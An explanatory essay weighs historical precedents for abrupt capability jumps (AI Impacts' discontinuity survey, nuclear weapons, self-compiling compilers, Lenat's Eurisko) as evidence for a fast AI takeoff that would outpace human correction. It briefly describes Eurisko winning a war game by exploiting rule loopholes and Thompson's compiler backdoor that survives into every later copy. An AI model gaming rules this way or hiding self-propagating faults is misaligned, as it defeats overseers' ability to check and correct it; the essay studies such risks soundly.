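# Historical precedents for abrupt capability jumps and the case for fast AI takeoff

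## How past jumps are used to argue for fast takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff and fear that it would leave AI developers no time to find and fix mistakes in their systems. To support this prediction, they often cite past inventions that leapt ahead of the trend, computers that helped engineers design better computers, and game-playing programs that overtook the best human players.

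I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many retellings leave out this condition, though a Gizmodo article on Good includes it. Good (1962) had sketched the same step in an essay where people educate a machine with the latent intelligence of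 a baby Newton, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument assumes each better machine builds a still better one. Even then, the total gain may be limited. If the first machine adds ten points on some scale of ability, its successor adds five, and the improvements continue with each gain half the last, the total never reaches twenty points. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers on this and treats the size of the returns as an open problem. If returns shrink quickly, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If they resemble those of the world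 economy, AI gradually raises the growth rate, an "intelligence combustion". Good's explosion occurs only if the returns are much larger and arrive quickly.

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more in turn. Ord uses the term broadly, to include loops in which humans still do almost all the work, loops with no humans in them, and loops whose gains soon run out. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices and to help write the code of new AI systems. An intelligence explosion goes much further, with AI accelerating AI progress so much that years of it happen in months or less.

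### Two measures of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, lists his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-month takeoff is moderate by his definition. The reason for counting a takeoff of months as fast is that engineers would have only that long to repair a faulty system.

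Bostrom also offered a simple account of what sets the speed, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives as an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of making it smarter. An AI that works on its own improvement adds to optimization power. Progress speeds up only if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance, which it won't if the easy improvements run out.

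In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, while at 3% a year the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will build it earlier, and slightly worse AI would already transform the economy.

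AI Impacts checked estimates of past world output for fast takeoffs in Christiano's sense, in which output doubles over some period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling in 4,000 years or less, and it probably also met the definition between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates of output for those millennia are sparse, so the two cases are weak evidence about rates. AI Impacts found no cases in the better-documented centuries since, which suggests that even the industrial revolution was not a fast takeoff in this sense.

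*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a weakness in the economic measure. AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect output noticeably until shortly before it dominates. If an AI sector makes up 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else grows at 3%, the world economy enters its first one-year doubling after about thirteen months, having grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years. Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, although AI grew at a constant rate with no jump. Yudkowsky objects to the measure for another reason. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over whether intermediate systems would affect world output at all. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep output near its trend until AI was powerful enough to get around them. Measuring takeoff in clock time avoids both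 problems and is more relevant to whether anyone can correct a fault.

### A jump, steady growth and growth that speeds up

Arguments from precedent often fail to distinguish between different patterns of change. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a measured trend. Its size is the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where ratings in 2007 jumped by a little more than five years' worth of earlier progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broadly human-level ability.) In exponential growth, the quantity grows by the same percentage each year, without a jump, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes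 less time than the one before.

A small calculation shows how differently these behave. In all three columns below, ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.1 a year.

| Year | One jump | Exponential growth | Growth that speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 8.75 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

In the jump column, ability rises by 0.1 every year, except that in year five a single invention delivers ten years of progress at once. In the exponential column, the speed of improvement is proportional to ability *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A*, and ability doubles about every seven years. In the last column, the speed is proportional to the square of ability, d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A*². The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months, and the formula gives an infinite value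 at year ten. An observer in year five would find the jump the most impressive of the three, but ability in that column then goes back to rising by 0.1 a year, while growth in the other two keeps accelerating.

The last column is an example of hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes such growth as a possible result of recursive self-improvement. Real quantities do not become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S. Some processes also grow faster than exponentially without heading for infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that much depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. A hyperbolic formula can still describe a large part of the growth well,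 and that part could contain all the change that matters to people living through it.

AI Impacts observes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step may be only a little faster than the last. If the steps became fast enough, people would experience the result much like a jump. But the two require different evidence. A graph with one large break followed by a return to the old slope is evidence that breaks happen, but it doesn't support the idea that progress will be faster afterward.

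### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument that a fast takeoff would end trial and error combines three claims: capability can jump, the gain quickly feeds back into further gains, and the whole process takes less time than the correction cycle, the time needed to notice a fault, find its cause, fix it and check the fix. Good's argument concerns only the second claim.

Precedents bear most directly on whether capability can jump. Long records of performance show how large past breaks in a trend have been. They also show how rare such breaks are, provided researchers count the technologies that improved smoothly as well as the dramatic cases people remember. The choice of what to measure matters too, because steady technical improvement can produce an abrupt change in usefulness. This is much of what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. Christiano reasoned that very powerful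 AI would follow merely powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that there is nearly always a precursor, but that it may have had almost no effect on the world. The Wright brothers, for example, built prototypes before the Flyer, but those were not simply slower versions of it. Both views can be right about the same invention, so a historical jump is useful evidence only if researchers specify whether what jumped was a component, a test score or something people wanted for its own sake.

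Judging the speed of feedback requires a different kind of record, one that follows a technology through several rounds. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything, so the existence of a loop in AI research proves little by itself. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

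Yudkowsky introduces the subject with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The reaction shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a pile of uranium and graphite to the point where each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the round before. The neutron level took two minutes to double because the pile depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the rounds would have been shorter and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

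Yudkowsky also objects to predicting AI's future from earlier feedback loops. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger or faster brain. An AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking through more hardware, higher speed and better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper. That is a fair reason not to treat the old growth rates as a ceiling. But if earlier loops lacked the feature that matters most in AI, their successes are also poor evidence for a fast takeoff, and the case has to rest on measurements of AI research itself.

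In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity probably survives advanced AI if this method keeps working. Wentworth gives fast takeoff as one reason it might stop working, because the first system to go through a sudden change in capability would have to be right at the first attempt. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.

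Speed matters here only relative to the time repairs take. If a correction cycle lasts three months, a company that builds a new generation of AI every year can complete four cycles before the successor arrives. If it builds a generation every month, three successors exist by the time its engineers have checked the repair to the original, and the faulty system may have helped build all three. Governments face the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

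A performance graph cannot settle this part of the argument because it does not show how long faults took to surface. Trial and error can also fail when a technology develops slowly. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and its harm, as Wentworth recounts, would have appeared only in a large-scale test lasting decades. Wentworth does not count fast takeoff among the most robust ways for trial and error to fail, and puts more weight on problems that stay hidden. A precedent for rapid progress is therefore at most half of the evidence here, and the rest is how quickly people noticed what was wrong and whether they could still act. Whether AI developers would get only one critical try is a separate question that depends on what a faulty system could do before anyone stopped it.

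### What to ask of each precedent

We can compare the historical cases by asking how large the gain was, how long one round of improvement took, whether the gain made its source better at producing further gains, and what stopped the gains.

Where a trend exists, years of earlier progress are a good unit for measuring a gain, because they allow comparison between gains as different as a faster algorithm and a stronger building material. The length of a round has to include all the time between one improvement and the next that depends on it. If a computer checks a new chip design in minutes but a factory takes many months to turn it into working chips, the round includes those months.

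A capability gain creates a feedback loop only if it improves the people or tools that produce the next gain. A faster computer can do this by shortening the work of computer designers, while a faster airplane does little for the people who design the next airplane. Even with computers, the effect is limited by how much of the design work is computing. If computing takes up a tenth of the designers' time, an infinitely fast machine would save them no more than that tenth.

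The reason a run of improvement ended matters as much as its speed. A program may have reached the best possible solution, its designers may have run out of easy ideas, or a slower step such as manufacturing may have limited the pace. An AI system could be far beyond human ability by the time it met any of these limits. Sometimes people end the process themselves, as Fermi's team did when it shut the Chicago pile down after twenty-eight minutes. The team could do so because it had worked out beforehand how the pile would behave and had left itself minutes to act.

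## How often technologies have jumped: a survey of 37 trends

The broadest evidence on how often capabilities jump comes from cases that AI Impacts collected over about five years, summarized in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). In ten cases, a single event advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Five more events clearly broke with the earlier trend and brought between ten and a hundred years of progress at once. Another 48 also came out at ten years or more, but the data before them were too sparse or uneven for a break in the trend to mean much.

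### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. These came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and a search of Google Images for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). For each technology they took up, the researchers chose a metric and collected its history. The choice of metric can affect whether a jump appears. For example, a new cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day without reducing the cost of cleaning it nearly as much.

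They then converted each gain into years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years, so the invention is 95 years early. Where growth had been exponential, the researchers made the same comparison using percentage growth.

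If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight, subtracting the years that have passed gives a jump of zero, even though people at the time would have noticed it.

A jump is "large" if it equals at least a hundred years of progress on the old trend. It is "robust" if, in a researcher's judgment, the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of that trend. This can be hard to judge. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But the record for Royal Navy ships fits a hyperbolic curve better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

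The totals on AI Impacts' pages vary partly because one event can break several records. The 63 events produced 88 jumps, and the ten largest clear cases account for 14 of those, in 12 trends. The number of trends is inconsistent. Grace gives 37 in the introduction and 38 in the summary. The investigation's main page also gives 38, which fits its percentages, since the 20 trends that had a jump of some kind are 53% of 38 but 54% of 37.

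### The ten large, robust jumps

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
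| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

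Several of these jumps came from steady progress that had no effect on the record until it crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner a few years later. Airplanes kept getting faster, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of progress in aviation all at once.

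The ballistic missile followed the same pattern. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already traveling extremely fast. The first one that could cut the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

In other cases, somebody wanted something nobody had wanted before. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. It fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth the trouble.

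Jumps were most common in features of a product that were not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts counted 16 such trends, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. It found no jumps in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, such as the real price of books, although good data on these was hard to find.

Some jumps also began periods of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but warns that this is a quick observation that needs checking.

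If progress does tend to speed up after a jump, that helps the case for fast takeoff a little, but the speedup need not come from a feedback loop. The new superconductors gave physicists a promising family of materials to search through, but didn't make them any better at searching. After some other jumps, progress stalled. Pyramid heights rose from 62.5 meters to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month, and its promoters took eight years to get another one working, with much of that time spent raising money.

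### Nuclear weapons and explosive power

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table and the most frequent example in arguments about AI. The usual measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from around 0.5 to around 2 on this scale. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. The calculation is then:

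log₂(4,500 / 2) × 500 years ≈ 11.1 × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the dates and strengths of particular explosives instead of these round numbers and gets about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000. Progress continued after the jump, and the best weapons of 1960 were five million times as powerful as TNT, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Grace also distinguishes this jump from Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, which is about how quickly one reaction grew.

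The cost of an explosion changed much less. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 money. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs gives $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power for the money. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason. When people care a great deal about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

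In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared the cost per death of atomic bombs and conventional explosives. Including development, wartime atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing, and by 1950 it was about ten times cheaper. So the bomb took about four years to build and another four to become much more cost-effective than conventional explosives. That was still very fast, and Christiano guessed that a four-year lead would have been enough for one country to dominate the others. Some readers disagreed, replying that the United States had few bombs in those years and that the slow aircraft that carried them were easy to shoot down.

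Even so, Christiano considers the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. There are only a few natural ways of storing energy, with an enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Engineers also can't make an atomic bomb cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, so there was no market for a poor early version, whereas AI developers do sell poor early versions of their products.

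### Chess programs and image recognition

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. For chess it used the ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph. (This is the jump that an earlier AI Impacts page put at just over five years.)

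The image recognition case was AlexNet, a neural network that competed in 2012 in ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that label photographs. AlexNet made far fewer mistakes than its rivals and helped convince researchers that neural networks were worth pursuing. AI Impacts estimated that it was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years of contest results. AI Impacts also looked at telecommunications cables, whose capacity has grown smoothly since 1840.

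These results are less reassuring than they seem, because a year of progress is a much larger improvement in a fast-moving field. When explosives were doubling in strength every 500 years, a 1.4% improvement would have counted as ten years of progress. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement. A four-year jump in AI would fall below the survey's ten-year threshold, but engineers could still lose four years they had expected to spend finding and fixing faults.

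### From striking cases to a base rate

About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, so AI Impacts calls this figure a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that jump. However, they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it, which would raise the figure.

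Even in this selected group, the average trend had a large jump only about once every thousand years. These jumps still accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. After the survey, Grace thought jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common".

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped AI Impacts with the history of ships, tried to get around the selection problem by taking fifty technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He judged that 19 of the technologies had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the fifty, or 24%, had made big jumps. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in fifty, or 8%.

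Both numbers are uncertain, because Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgment, and admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. The assumption that a third would pass has some support, since AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had made big jumps and had found large, robust ones in three. But some entries, such as robotics, are whole fields in which at least one jump is likely. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and about a 2% chance each year if AI is a technology that jumps. Sempere said this adjustment came from forecasting experience and could change a lot with more thought.

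Readers of Sempere's estimate also objected that some jumps come from sudden spending and have little to do with technical discovery. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Forecasters can look for this kind of jump by asking whether somebody could suddenly outspend everyone else. One reader asked this about AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million. A secret trillion-dollar program would have been ten thousand times larger, but the computing used for the largest AI systems was growing so fast that the program would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

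The objection explains some jumps but doesn't show that they are harmless. A laboratory that gains four years of progress by spending more money has to find the same faults as one that gains them through a clever idea. The objection does suggest that the biggest jumps from spending should come early, while a field is small and cheap.

### What the survey can predict about AI

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this history. Christiano expects jumps mainly where few people have been trying. A large laboratory can leap ahead in a field where only lone programmers had worked, as happened with Go programs, but a company is unlikely to leap ahead of an industry that has already invested hundreds of billions of dollars. Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argues that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day,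 an earlier and slightly worse one could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have begun with the earlier one.

Yudkowsky doubts that money spent on a field reaches the idea that turns out to matter. The Wright brothers' work accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport. In a trillion-dollar AI industry, somebody could still put a billion dollars into the decisive approach before anyone else had put in a hundred million. Yudkowsky also distrusts the graphs because people can always find some measure that rose smoothly once they know how a technology developed, but they don't know beforehand which measure to watch.

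The Atlantic crossings partly support both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. The speed and range of airplanes improved gradually, as Christiano would expect, and a forecaster who plotted airplanes and ships together could have estimated when airplanes would overtake ships, which is the method Christiano recommends for AI. But the forecaster would have had to know in 1910 to plot airplanes, which is Yudkowsky's objection. The method would have failed for nuclear weapons, because a few years before the first bomb most physicists didn't think one was possible.

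The two did find one prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but only by a factor of about two. Christiano had also warned that trends were a poor guide in an area where researchers had so far spent little.

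AI Impacts also reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI and found none convincing. One is that humans achieved vastly more than other apes after a relatively small biological change, so a small change in AI might have a similar effect. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities and should find the intermediate steps. It adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual intelligence.

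Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple method, so whoever finds it gets everything at once. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things and few of them caused jumps. A third argument is that a developer with one human-level AI could soon run huge numbers of copies. But all software can be copied, and a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as easy to copy. Copying would therefore amplify a jump that had some other cause, but AI Impacts doubts that it could start one.

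AI Impacts calls the matter an open question. The weak point in its case is that it compares these arguments with an "extremely low base rate" of jumps, a phrase it published in 2018 and kept in a 2020 update, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished survey has fifteen clear ones. The replies to the individual arguments don't depend on that number, but anyone who accepts them should still start from a somewhat higher chance of a jump than "extremely low" implies. AI Impacts says it would raise its own estimate if there were a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

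## Compilers, and programs that rewrite themselves

Most of the technologies in the AI Impacts survey did little to produce their own successors. Compilers are different because they are themselves software, so programmers can use one compiler to build the next.

A compiler translates human-readable code, such as C or FORTRAN, into instructions that a processor can carry out. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the program faster or smaller without changing its results. For example, if a calculation inside a loop gives the same answer on every pass, the compiler can move it outside the loop so it runs only once.

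John Backus's team at IBM released the first FORTRAN compiler in 1957, when most programmers still wrote machine instructions by hand. The team described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement FORTRAN program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer guessed that writing the instructions by hand would have taken three days, plus time to find the errors, and that the result would have run no faster. This is a single anecdote from the people who built the compiler, but it shows that the jump was in how quickly a programmer could write a program rather than in how fast the program ran.

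Savings of this kind can also make the next compiler easier to write. The first FORTRAN compiler took about 18 person-years. By the 1980s students could write a substantial compiler in a one-semester course, according to the standard textbook by Aho, Sethi and Ullman, which credits better languages and tools as well as better theory. But people still had to decide what the next compiler should do differently, and the new tools helped less with that.

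### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so the compiler can translate its own source code. This looks like it could allow recursive self-improvement, in which an optimizing compiler makes a faster copy of itself and that copy makes a still faster one.

Suppose an older compiler with no optimizations translates a new optimizing compiler. The resulting copy is slow and takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code. It produces an optimized copy that runs 1.5 times faster. The optimized copy compiles the same source code in 67 seconds but produces an exact copy of itself, so every later pass also takes 67 seconds.

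The improvement stops because both copies follow the same rules for translating and optimizing code. The optimized copy only applies them faster. Each round takes about a minute, which would be a very short generation time for any technology, but the speed doesn't help because further rounds add no improvement.

The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, rely on this as a test. In the standard build, an existing compiler translates GCC's source code into a working copy. That copy compiles the same source to make a second copy, and the second compiles it to make a third. The build then compares the second and third copies, which should match because the same rules produced both from the same source. A mismatch means there is an error. If each copy of GCC improved on the last, the build would fail this test every time.

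The comparison can't catch every fault. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. The compiler also added the code that did this to any new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete that code from the source, and every later copy would still match because they would all contain the same fault. A fault can therefore pass through many generations of a system even if the system never improves.

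In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a partial exception to the rule that self-compilation stops after one gain. Imagine a compiler with so many possible optimizations to try that it always runs out of time. A faster copy would get through more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the second pass raises the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before:

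20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic. A real compiler would probably do worse, because its designers would have it try the most promising optimizations first.

### How much faster compilers have made programs

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Proebsting's law is partly a joke about Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. The estimate assumes that optimization makes a program run four times faster and that researchers took 36 years to achieve this, which works out to one doubling every 18 years.

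Proebsting also suggested testing the law by running programs with the compiler's optimizations turned on and off. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, did this with two standard sets of test programs on a 600-megahertz workstation. For the optimized versions, Scott used the best speeds the manufacturer had reported for a nearly identical machine. Scott compiled the unoptimized versions and averaged three runs.

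| Type of program | Average speedup | Range | Gain per year since 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly whole-number work, such as compressing files | 3.3 times | 2.4 to 5.0 | 2.8% |
| Scientific calculation | 8.1 times | 3.5 to 17.3 | 4.9% |

These speedups amount to a doubling about every 26 years for the ordinary programs and every 15 years for the scientific ones. Computer hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

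Even with optimization turned off, the compiler used some techniques that improve code, so Scott's figures may understate what compiler research had achieved. But the result for scientific programs could be too high, because Scott used a different compiler for the slow versions, which might explain part of the gap. The test also measures only the total progress made by a single date, so it can't show whether that progress was steady.

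A programmer's blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares versions of LLVM, a popular set of compiler tools, from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law predicts that code compiled with the newer version should run about 1.5 times as fast. On a graphics library of 8,500 lines, it was generally only 10% to 20% faster, and a few routines ran up to 5% slower. The programmer joked that the law should be changed to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing. He or she didn't claim the test was scientific, and the library's developers had already tuned the code carefully, which left the compiler less to improve.

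The newer compiler also took about 2.2 times as long to produce optimized code. Anyone who used it to build software, including the next compiler, had to wait longer for each optimized build. So ten years of improvement in the product made this part of the next round slower. (Builds without optimization, which programmers often use for everyday testing, took only 13% longer.)

Proebsting concluded that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive. The computer scientist Bill Pugh replied that nobody would give up a threefold speedup, and that optimization also helps programmers by letting them write in convenient languages without losing speed. Measurements of program speed therefore miss some of what compilers contribute to later software. But they are still good evidence that the direct loop, in which faster compilers make faster compilers, has been very weak.

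### Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules

A compiler's rules stay the same until a person changes them. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began building a program that could change its own rules.

The idea came from the failure of an earlier program, AM. Lenat had given AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples. AM arrived at the prime numbers by looking for numbers with very few divisors. But Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM became less productive after about 200 discoveries, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that heuristics for exploring sets worked poorly for the arithmetic AM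 had found.

In the new program, Eurisko, the heuristics were themselves concepts that it could test, combine and rewrite. Eurisko could therefore apply a heuristic for improving heuristics to that same heuristic.

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes giving the program 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between different versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won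 again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time.

Eurisko had substantial help from Lenat in these wins. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he went through the results, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

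Eurisko had much less success at improving itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Eurisko also learned to speed up parts of its own code by replacing a slow test of whether two things are equal with a faster one, but most such changes did nothing or introduced errors. Lenat also let Eurisko edit the procedure that controlled the whole program, but every attempt created bugs.

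Lenat attributed much of the difficulty to the length of the code that AM and Eurisko altered to make new ideas. A small change to a short piece of code often produces something meaningful, but it usually breaks a long one. AM had done well because Lisp, its programming language, can express many simple mathematical ideas in a line or two, whereas heuristics were much longer. Over several years, Lenat divided the heuristics into small labeled parts and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, after which Eurisko began to find useful heuristics more often. Eurisko could define some new kinds of parts itself, but a person had done most of the work of restarting the loop.

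By the end of the 1980s Lenat put more weight on a lack of knowledge. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little will learn slowly. Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already set out a plan to supply the missing knowledge by hand. Lenat expected their system, Cyc, to begin learning mostly on its own in about 1994, but it didn't.

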